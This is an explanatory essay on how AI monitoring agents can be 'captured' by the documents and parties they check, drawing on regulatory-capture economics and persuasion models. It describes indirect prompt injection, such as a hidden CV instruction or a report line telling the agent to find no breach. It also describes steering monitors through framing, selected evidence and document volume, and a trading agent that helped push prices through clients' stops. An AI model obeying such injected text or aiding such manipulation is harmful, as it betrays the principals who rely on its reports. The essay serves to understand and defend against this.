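# Capture of AI monitoring agents by the documents and actors they monitor

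## AI agents as monitors, and what it means to capture one

An AI monitoring agent is a program, built on a large language model, that reads documents or watches another party on someone's behalf and reports what it finds. People and institutions use such agents to review papers, screen advertisements, check code and follow what regulators do. The monitored parties write much of what the agents read, and they want favorable reports. Government has long had a similar problem, which scholars call capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The term also fits an AI agent whose judgments shift in favor of the party it monitors.

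Suppose a residents' group lives beside a factory. Every quarter the factory files a compliance report with emissions readings, maintenance logs and an explanation for each breach. Nobody in the group has time to read all this, so the group sets up an AI agent to read each report and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The group is the *principal*, the person or institution a monitor works for. The agent is the *monitor*, which checks another party and reports or decides. The factory is the *monitored party*, and as is often the case, it also supplies the evidence. Human inspectors and auditors are monitors too. An AI agent that reads, judges or acts for a principal is an *AI delegate*.

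### The appeal of a cheap monitor

Monitoring often takes more effort than it is worth to any one person who would gain from it. Suppose the factory's breaches cost each of 2,000 households $50 a year, and a proper reading of the reports takes a week. Together the households lose $100,000 a year, but none of them would give up a week to save $50. The factory would have to pay the whole cost of a new filter, and it can pay people to argue about it full time. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese trace this argument to two older works. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, and Mancur Olson showed in 1965 how the difficulty of acting together favours concentrated interests over the broad public. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), gave the example of American quotas on imported oil, which raised the country's bill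 for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. He expected that a direct and informed vote would reject the quotas, but such votes don't happen because voting issue by issue is far too burdensome.

Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, a March 2026 essay by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes a "tireless, automated delegate" for every citizen. It could follow city council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, file comments on proposed rules and track what elected representatives do between elections. Large institutions are moving in the same direction. Hall notes that JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote $7 trillion in client assets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes possible future proxies that could help people decide on hundreds of ballot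 questions, or even vote on their behalf.

Both texts attach conditions. According to AI Frontiers, a proxy fails if it leans towards someone else's views or if somebody hacks it. In Hall's own experiment, an AI system recommended votes on shareholder proposals. Its advice matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, a newsletter on AI research, inferred that politicians might pay for campaigns aimed at the agents.

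Residents who have no time to read the factory's reports also have no time to check whether their agent read them well. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the economics and law of principals and agents to this kind of delegation. He warns that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) may work poorly on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

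### Orders and documents in one stream

When the residents' agent starts work, its software combines the group's instructions and the factory's report into one text, called the prompt. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the most likely next token until the answer is complete. Developers can label the report as data and train the model to give the instructions priority. But the labels are just more text in the prompt, and the training makes the model more likely to prioritize the instructions without guaranteeing that it will. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the report that looks like an order.

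Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys text as an instruction when the developer meant it as data. It is *indirect* when the text is in a document the model reads, so the attacker never has to access the system directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

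Systems mixed data with commands long before language models. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection with the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so callers could control it by whistling. In the 1980s a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs a user's entry as a command.

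David C thinks the database comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a designer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Designers can make the trick harder and limit the damage, but he thinks they may never eliminate it, and he advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

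Perfectly separating instructions from data would only partly protect a monitoring agent. The residents want the factory's report to affect their agent's judgment, since that is the point of reading it. A factory that could no longer slip in commands could still influence the agent through its choice of words and figures. Researchers have studied this subtler kind of influence on regulators for decades.

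### From bought regulators to honest ones

In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, gave an early statement of the idea of capture. In a letter, he advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the older such a commission grew, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, report that this letter inspired the political scientists Marver Bernstein and Samuel Huntington. Their work in the 1950s, including Bernstein's 1955 book on administrative agencies, gave capture theory its first academic form.

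Stigler made the harsher claim that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit, above all to keep out new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed any new trunk airlines by the time he wrote. He also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran mostly long hauls and so were less threatened by trucking, and where roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck serving one railroad station to carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, which competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000. He argued that officials respond to political support, which industries are better organised than consumers to supply.

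Later writers found routes to capture that need no payment or favour. A regulator may give way because it fears political or legal retaliation. In Carpenter and Moss's volume, James Kwak describes *cultural capture*, in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions and vocabulary after years of contact, perhaps without noticing. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) explains how agencies can fail even when officials want to protect the public, because regulated firms present most of the information on which those officials base their decisions. Economists have built formal models of how control of information steers an honest monitor.

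These later accounts matter most for AI delegates. An agent has no career to advance or campaign to fund, so the theory's claims about self-interest barely apply to it, but those about information apply almost unchanged.

### Why capture is hard to prove

Suppose the factory asks the regulator for a looser limit on some pollutant and gets it. That may be capture, or the old limit may have been pointless. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay by Coglianese, breaks a charge of capture into three claims: that industry influenced the decision, that it gained, and that the public lost. Each is hard to show. Lobbying is visible, but to measure its influence we would need to know what the regulator would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A firm that talks a regulator down from tens of billions of dollars in costs to a few billion has gained compared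 with the stricter rule, but still pays billions more than it would with no rule. The public may also be better off if the stricter rule would have cost far more than it was worth. Laziness and incompetence can also produce policies that happen to suit industry.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically that a regulator can favour some firms without being captured by them. In its model, a drug regulator learns about a product's dangers from noisy trial results and must decide when to approve it. All firms have equal political influence, but those that submit many products still get faster approvals, because the regulator knows them better and has less to learn by waiting. This holds even for firms whose safety reputation is below average. Stigler had advised scholars to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, but that deduction fails if a neutral regulator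 can produce the same effects as a captured one.

People also have motives for alleging capture. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studies 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and argues that the losers of a policy fight apply the label differently from the winners.

Scholars disagree about the burden of proof. Carpenter and Moss set a high one, requiring a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated firms favour, and let the agency rebut the presumption. His rule is easier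 to apply, but Carpenter's model gives reason to be cautious about relying on it.

### A working test

A workable test for capture has four parts and applies to both human and AI monitors. A monitor is captured when its judgments are systematically biased, the bias favours the monitored party, the bias conflicts with the monitor's mandate, and the monitored party's influence causes it.

The mandate stands in for the public interest, which has no generally accepted definition. Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we can judge an agency by the statutes Congress has passed. For an AI delegate, the equivalent standard is what its principal asked for. The residents can write their request down, though no instruction covers every case.

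The word "systematic" separates capture from random error. Suppose the residents' agent judges 200 reports, half of which contain a breach. If it misses ten breaches and raises ten false alarms, it is unreliable, but its mistakes don't favor the factory. If it misses twenty breaches and raises no false alarms, its mistakes all favor the factory. The factory might still not be the cause of this bias, since some models may be lenient with everyone. People who study government agencies can't make an inspector forget what a lobbyist said, but the residents can have a fresh copy of the agent judge the same readings with the factory's explanations removed. If the bias disappears, the explanations caused it.

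Persuasion by good evidence is harder to distinguish from capture, because it also moves the monitor in the factory's favour. If the factory proves with a calibration record that a sensor was faulty, and the agent withdraws its alarm, the agent has done its job. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the same move would have worked if the factory had been guilty. A guilty factory would have no genuine record of a faulty sensor, but it could write an equally soothing paragraph about its commitment to clean air.

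Unlike Carpenter and Moss's test, this one does not require intent. Free Systems found that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because the models could reach a lot of the party's own web content and very little from established newspapers or other parties. Voters get the same slanted advice whether or not the party planned this, though intent matters for deciding whom to blame.

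Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. Likewise, a slightly captured agent may serve the residents better than no agent, but a badly captured one could be worse than none because its reassurance would stop them from checking for themselves.

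### Five channels of influence

The factory can influence the agent's judgment through *commands*, *framing*, *selection of evidence*, *volume* and *repeated dealings*. Commands are prompt injections, such as a line in the report, perhaps invisible to a human reader, that instructs the agent to find no breach. It is debatable whether this is capture or just a security fault.

Framing means presenting the same facts so that the monitor judges them differently. "Exceeded the limit on two days" and "met the limit on 363 days out of 365" describe the same year. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an experiment with an AI trading agent, shows that the effect of framing can depend on who does it. When a trading partner spoke of its losses, the agent became more willing to help push the price of silver through clients' stops, the preset levels at which their orders trigger automatically. When the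 agent's own management used similar language, the agent increased its own trading instead. The agent was a trader rather than a monitor, so the result applies to the residents' case only by analogy.

Selection controls what the monitor sees, so a report can mislead it even when every statement is true. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) models a firm that reports its results in repeated rounds to an auditor, who chooses which rounds to examine. The firm can exploit the schedule, shape the evidence, or use its discretion over how to define a measure. The factory might do this by running its dirtiest process between sampling dates, leaving out a monitoring station, or reporting a monthly average that hides a bad afternoon. These tactics are not specific to AI, as the paper acknowledges.

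The factory can overwhelm the monitor with volume. It can attach thousands of pages of accurate appendices and leave the one damaging table somewhere in the middle. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls control gained this way *information capture*. An agent that reads quickly and cheaply should resist it better than a tired official, but that needs to be tested.

Repeated dealings influence an agent over time, as in Kwak's cultural capture. An agent that keeps a record of past exchanges with the factory carries its earlier concessions into each new judgment. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, earlier conversation accounted for much of the framing effect. The experiment also ran a second model, Ministral 3 14B, through five neutrally worded episodes that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the model's chance choices. In two episodes, the model went along with the first improper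 request and then with 83% and 50% of such requests. In the other three, it never went along with any. Five episodes are very few, but in these the first answer, which depended on chance, set the pattern for later ones.

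## How control of information steers an honest monitor

Economists have modelled selection of evidence more closely than the other four channels. Most of their models assume an idealized monitor that has no bias, makes no errors of logic and knows that the other side wants to influence it. The economists then work out how far a party that controls the evidence can still change the monitor's decisions.

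### Silence as bad news

In one well-known case, the monitored party gains nothing by controlling the evidence. Suppose the factory holds a sealed meter reading of its emissions for the quarter. It can show the reading to the residents' agent or withhold it, but it can't falsify it, because the agent can verify it. Evidence like this is called *hard evidence*.

The reading is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tonnes, all equally likely, and the factory wants the agent's estimate to be as low as possible. If the agent took silence to mean an average quarter, it would estimate 30 tonnes, so a factory with a reading of 10 or 20 would do better to show it. Silence would then mean 30, 40 or 50, which average 40, so a factory with 30 would show its reading too. That leaves 40 and 50, which average 45, so a factory with 40 would also show its reading. Only a factory with 50 has no reason to show its reading,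 so the agent can infer 50 tonnes from silence, a result economists call *unravelling*.

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a single self-interested party can be enough, without any competition, as long as the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter to the decision and knows what each party wants.

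These are demanding conditions. Suppose the meter breaks down in half of all quarters, at random, and a factory with a broken meter can't prove that it broke. Silence may now be innocent. Factories with readings of 10, 20 or 30 still show them, but those with 40 or 50 keep quiet and hide among the factories with broken meters. The agent's best estimate for a silent factory is

(0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50)) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 34 tonnes.

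The agent has made no mistake, and its estimates are right on average. But its estimate of 34 tonnes benefits a factory that emitted 50 and harms factories with broken meters, which emitted 30 on average.

Unravelling also fails if the monitor isn't sceptical. In the 1986 model, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises it, an unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what somebody shows it. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people likewise think too little about what a sender has left out. Parties with opposed interests can help, since one side often wants to show what the other hides. But Milgrom and Roberts warn that such competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

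*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is expensive, an extra source of information can leave the receiver worse off. A factory with mildly good news expects the other source to move the residents towards the truth anyway, so it doesn't pay to prove its case. When hiding evidence is expensive instead, an extra source can leave the residents better off, because a factory with bad news expects the other source to expose it and gains less by hiding. Penalties can make hiding expensive. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

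An AI monitor doesn't automatically meet the condition of scepticism, because a page missing from the report adds nothing to its prompt. If the residents' instructions list the eight monitoring stations that the permit requires, the agent can notice that the report covers only seven. Without the list, it may have no way to know an eighth exists. The evidence may not be hard either. A cryptographically signed meter file is hard evidence if the agent has a tool to check the signature, but a figure typed into a report is only a claim.

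### A perfect reasoner who convicts too often

Unravelling assumes that the factory already has the facts. Often the factory also decides which facts to generate, by choosing where to put a sensor or which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how valuable this power is, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she convicts. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result honestly,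 and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

Take 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since 30% is below her threshold. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with a blunter one. He designs it to flag all 30 guilty defendants and also 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. When the judge sees a flag, she applies Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

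P(guilty | flag) = (0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so she convicts all 60 flagged defendants, or 60% of all defendants. She is right to do so on the evidence before her, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
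|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's design | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor can't push the rate above 60%, because a rational judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the starting belief, here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. More generally, let *p* be the share of guilty defendants and *t* the probability at which the judge convicts, with *p* below *t*. The prosecutor does best by flagging all the guilty defendants and adding innocent ones until the guilty share of the flagged group falls to *t*. The flagged group then makes up *p*/*t* of all defendants. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, he would get convictions in a third of cases, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

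The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100, the same number as with no investigation, but every error now favours the prosecutor. She meets all four parts of the test for capture because her errors are systematic, favour the party supplying the evidence, conflict with her mandate to reach just verdicts, and result from the prosecutor's choice of investigation.

The same arithmetic applies to the factory. Suppose that 30% of quarters are clean and the residents' agent raises an alarm whenever a dirty quarter is more likely than a clean one. The factory adopts a sampling plan under which all clean quarters and three in seven dirty quarters pass. The agent then clears the factory in 60% of quarters. The factory's report contains no false figures or hidden instructions, and the agent reasons without error, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent this kind of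 capture.

The prosecutor's strategy depends on the judge having only two options, to convict or acquit. She acquits a defendant with a 30% chance of guilt just as she would one with a 0% chance, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the unflagged look more innocent. If the residents' agent instead reported its probability that the quarter was clean, and the factory wanted that number to be high on average, no choice of test would help the factory, because a test can't change the average. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a related case in which a lobbyist funds a study to sway a well-meaning politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none at all, except at one exact degree of disagreement where every study is equally good. They conclude that if biased industry studies do benefit their sponsors, the audience may not be fully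 rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the parties' preferences may differ from those in the example. Having the agent report a probability helps the residents only if they don't then apply a pass mark of their own.

The agent's default verdict also affects whether the factory supplies evidence. If the agent clears the factory unless it sees proof of a breach, and most quarters are clean, the factory gains nothing by supplying evidence. An agent that starts from suspicion at least gives the factory a reason to supply some.

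The prosecutor also has to know the judge's threshold. If he aims for 0.5 and she requires 0.55, she acquits even the defendants he flags. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can benefit even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, but only if he doesn't underestimate that aversion. *Bayesian Persuasion* also assumes that he knows the share of guilty defendants. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes this assumption and considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and must infer from that what the share might be.

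An AI monitor may be easier to steer than a judge, because nobody can test a thousand slightly different versions of the evidence on a judge. If the residents' agent uses a publicly available model, the factory can run the same model on draft reports and see which ones pass. It would still have to guess the residents' private instructions, so those are worth keeping secret.

An AI monitor may also know less than the judge, who can discount a flag correctly because she knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. The monitor often sees only the results, and may take a passed test at face value when the test was easy to pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a rational judge would gain the prosecutor more than he gains in their model, but this limit does not protect a monitor that reasons badly.

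The main assumption *Bayesian Persuasion* makes about the prosecutor is that he can't hide or distort a result once he has it. The paper argues that this is less restrictive than it looks, because he may keep results back if the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider it. A factory with no such duty could run five tests and mention one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies cases in between, such as a central bank that usually issues its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers, and the reader can't tell which has happened.

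Independent evidence reduces the sender's influence. A flagged defendant is exactly as likely to be innocent as guilty, so even a little more information would improve the judge's decision. The residents should double-check the quarters in which the factory passed its own test. The factory would adjust its sampling plan if it expected such checks, but it would have to allow for evidence it doesn't control.

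### Paying a supervisor to find nothing

So far this section has assumed that the monitor is honest. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) considers coalitions that members of an organisation form against the people above them. These coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and the flow of information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988, published 1991) applies the idea to regulatory capture.

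In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly through an agency. The firm's costs are either low or high, and Congress can't tell which. The agency sometimes finds out and otherwise learns nothing. The agency's evidence is verifiable, so it can't invent a finding, but it can hide one by claiming it found nothing.

A low-cost firm profits from Congress's ignorance. It can pose as a high-cost firm, meet the easier cost target with less effort and keep the difference. The paper writes this profit as

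Φ(*e*) = ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δβ),

where *e* is the effort to cut costs that Congress asks of a high-cost firm, ψ is what effort costs the firm's managers, and Δβ is the gap in unit costs between the two types of firm. The low-cost firm can reach the same target with Δβ less effort, so Φ is the most it would spend to keep the agency quiet.

Some of that spending never reaches the agency. A bribe carries legal risk, and an official would rather have the cash value of an expensive dinner than the dinner. Suppose the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. Let *s*₁ be the agency's income from Congress when it reports that the firm has low costs, and *s*₀ its income when it reports nothing. Congress's reward defeats the side payment when

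(1 + λ)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ Φ(*e*), or *s*₁ − *s*₀ ≥ Φ(*e*) ÷ (1 + λ).

If the firm stands to gain $900,000 from silence and must spend $1.50 to give the agency $1 of benefit, it can offer the agency at most $600,000 in benefits. Congress therefore has to pay the agency at least $600,000 more for a finding than for an empty report. Congress can offer a smaller reward when side payments are less efficient.

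Rewards on this scale are expensive, so Congress also lowers the stake, Φ, by requiring less cost-cutting from high-cost firms, which reduces what a low-cost firm gains by imitating them. This increases waste and, when the agency has found nothing, makes high-cost firms' output more expensive. No bribe is ever paid in the model, but the threat of one still makes the public worse off. Laffont and Tirole therefore call attempts at collusion the "tip of the iceberg" and treat the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it as the larger, hidden part. They also note that cash bribes are uncommon. Officials are more often influenced by the hope of a later job in the industry, by friendships, or by a firm's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

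Because the agency can hide evidence but not invent it, only groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance have a reason to bribe the agency. High-cost firms produce less when Congress is uninformed, so if production causes pollution, environmentalists gain from the agency's silence. Consumers who want more output have no reason to bribe the agency, because they benefit when it reports the truth. If Congress can't do without the firm's output, better-organised environmentalists even raise the firm's profits, since both they and the firm want Congress to stay uninformed.

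An AI delegate fits this model badly because it has no income or career. The factory can't bribe it, and the residents can't reward it for reporting a breach. A hidden instruction in the report takes almost no effort to write, and no reward to the agent would offset it. The agent's evidence may also be soft, because a model that writes its findings in prose can invent a breach as well as overlook one. Parties who want a false alarm therefore have a reason to influence it too.

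The condition still applies to the people around the agent. If the company that runs it also sells software to the factory, the residents' fees have to outweigh what the factory can offer that company. The same conflict of interest arises with human auditors, such as the pollution auditors in Gujarat whom the factories picked and paid. Lowering the stakes doesn't depend on the monitor's motives, because the factory has less to gain by distorting a report from the agent if no single report decides much.

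### Two advocates instead of one investigator

Rewards also affect how hard a monitor looks. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation of why courts and governments so often assign people to argue one side, even though their goal is to find the truth.

Beniers and colleagues restate the model in a simple form. A decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. If the evidence supports only one policy, the decision-maker should choose it. If there is evidence for both policies, or for neither, the status quo is best. Searching for evidence takes effort that nobody else can verify, and a contract can't specify what counts as good evidence, so the decision-maker can only tie pay to the final decision.

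Suppose one investigator is responsible for finding evidence on both sides of a decision and receives a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo. Each search takes $100 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. Searching only one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both sides earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search raises the chance of a bonus by only eight percentage points, because evidence on both sides cancels out and leads to the same decision as finding nothing. To make both searches worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $100 ÷ 0.08 = $1,250, which pays the investigator $600 on average for $200 of work. Paying for the status quo instead doesn't solve the problem, since the investigator can get that result by doing nothing.

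Now give each side to a different person, who earns a bonus only when the decision goes that way. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of about $417 covers the $100 of effort. The two advocates together cost $200 on average and search both sides fully. If *x* is the chance that a search succeeds and *K* its cost, the two bonuses are

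one investigator: *K* ÷ (*x*(1 − 2*x*)), each advocate: *K* ÷ (*x*(1 − *x*)).

As *x* approaches one half, the investigator's bonus grows without limit. Above one half, no payment based on the decision alone will make one person search both sides.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* adds another argument for advocates. It compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who relies on two self-interested parties. Even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, relying on the parties works strictly better, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Unravelling helps to explain this, since we can learn more from a party's silence when we know the party is better informed.

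Advocates don't always gather more information, though. In Beniers and colleagues' model, the search runs over two periods. If the advocate for A finds evidence early, the best result B's advocate can still get is the status quo. B's advocate then stops looking unless the status quo also pays. Paying for the status quo keeps the search going, but advocates can then sometimes be paid without doing any work. Having them search one after the other reduces this waste, because the second advocate's pay can depend on what the first found. However, the decision then takes longer, or each side gets less time to search.

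Cross-examination can also do harm. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models two parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. Letting each party test the other, to persuade the court that its opponent has held something back, makes decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. Two opposed advocates also don't balance each other if one has much more money. A factory can afford many more searches than a residents' group, and may be the only side that can pay for a laboratory.

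The problem that *Advocates* solves mostly doesn't arise with an AI monitor. The monitor doesn't weigh its effort against a bonus, so the residents can instruct one agent to look for evidence on both sides and have little reason, under the paper's economic model, to hire two. They might still want two agents to catch errors of reasoning, an idea researchers have tested in experiments with debating AI models. But the advocates in the economic model find new facts. If the residents run two copies of the same agent, one arguing for a breach and one against, and give both only the factory's report, neither can find the monitoring station that the report leaves out.

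## Volume of information: the EPA's air toxics rules

Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American law encourages information capture, in which a party gains control of a decision through the volume of information it supplies rather than by winning the argument. Her main examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) pollution rules.

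### How a flood of paper wins control

A US agency usually makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, inviting written comments from anyone and then issuing a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to consider the comments, and courts generally take this to mean answering every significant one. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a food-safety rule on whitefish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had not answered an important technical comment. In 1994 another court ruled against the EPA for ignoring comments that the EPA considered too vague.

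Courts also tend to reject objections that nobody raised during the comment period, so a careful lawyer raises every possible point in detail. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, but agencies set no limit on comments. A trade association told Coglianese that the EPA's proposals and the association's comments took up about a foot and a half of shelf. When the dispute reached court, the association had to cut its case to 100 pages to meet a page limit. It dropped many points, and conceded that on some of them it had been "just whining". Wagner calls the lack of any duty to condense submissions *filter failure*, a term she takes from the writer Clay Shirky.

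Everyone else then has to read it all. A company with a plant at stake can pay lawyers and engineers to keep up, but an environmental group has to fund the same work from donations, and few donors care about details such as how often tank seals are inspected. As the issues multiply, taking part costs the group more and brings it less, so it drops out, sometimes halfway through. Its absence also makes the agency's work harder, because the group would have pointed out which of the industry's claims were weak or irrelevant.

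The industry writes most of the agency's record and makes most of the threats to sue. As a deadline approaches, the agency's easiest course is to concede points that nobody else is watching. This can happen even if the officials are honest and determined to resist pressure, and even if the industry never planned it.

Wagner illustrates the argument with a rule on storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The EPA required tight lids on most tanks. To detect worn seals, it asked for a yearly visual inspection by a company employee, though it could have required continuous monitors or regular checks with a gas detector. The inspection records stay at the plant. A company that finds a leak has 45 days to fix it and can give itself two 30-day extensions.

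The tank rule was part of a package whose final version ran to 223 pages and more than 195,000 words and covered over 100 contested issues. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tank section, along with two public-interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The EPA didn't explain in the final rule why the inspections are so lenient, and nothing in the rule shows that anyone objected. Wagner infers that the groups outside industry couldn't keep up and that the EPA had to choose which issues to fight over. The record fits her account but doesn't prove it, since the agency may have had reasons it didn't write down.

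### Ninety rules, from first contact to final revision

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) looked for a wider pattern in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, nearly all of those the agency had issued for major industrial sources. Each rule covers one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting older kinds of capture, such as gifts and the promise of jobs. If its rules still favoured industry, the rulemaking process was a more likely cause than corrupt staff.

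Law students used the index of each rule's docket, the official file of documents and contacts, to record who had communicated with the agency and when. They also used the EPA's summary of the significant comments on each proposal to record whether each comment asked for a stronger or weaker rule and whether the agency agreed.

| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
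| Share of formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |
| Rules they alone challenged after publication | 9 | 4 |

The imbalance was greatest before the public saw a proposal, a stage that lasted almost four years on average. Industry had 120 informal contacts for every one from a public-interest group. (This ratio comes from the paper's own averages. Its text says "at least 170 times", and a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, repeats a similar figure.) State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule. Industry and the EPA also had another 86 exchanges per rule over the agency's formal requests for information, and the EPA started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. The EPA therefore invited much of this contact because it was looking for facts that only the industry had.

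Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA changed the rule in response to about 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These averages imply that about 16 of the 22 requests sought a weaker rule. If the EPA had accepted both kinds of request at the same rate, about three quarters of its changes would still have weakened the rules. By this rough estimate, most of the tilt toward weaker rules came from who made the requests, and only a small part from how the EPA responded.

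After publication, the two sides were closer to equal. Industry alone challenged nine rules, public-interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged another seven. The EPA later revised 70% of the 90 rules at least once and made most of those revisions without inviting comments.

Public-interest groups were also active at the start. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public-interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to them. These suits require little technical reading, because the only questions are whether Congress set a deadline and whether the agency missed it. That fits the idea that the burden of processing information keeps these groups out of the technical stages. The suits may have backfired, though, because a rushed agency depends even more on the industry for facts.

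### What the study leaves open

The EPA's summaries rarely identify who made a comment, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public-interest groups. In support, they point out that rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public-interest groups. They attribute this to both sides commenting more on the same rules. If so, some rules may have had more to dispute and correct, and the correlation is weak evidence of influence.

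The coding was also unreliable. When two students coded the same material, their agreement on some measures fell well below the usual standard of 0.75, and it was as low as 0.36 on changes that favoured public-interest groups. The students also could not tell large changes from small ones, so a new exemption for a whole group of plants counted the same as some extra flexibility in how to meet a limit.

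The EPA may also have opened with strict proposals because it expected to give ground. Wagner and colleagues doubt this because courts judge each objection separately, without giving credit for a fair overall compromise, and the agency can't predict how many objections it will face. They add that environmental groups won five of the six decided cases over these rules. But people tend to sue over the worst rules, so those wins are weak evidence about the other 84. Nobody can settle the question without the agency's earliest drafts.

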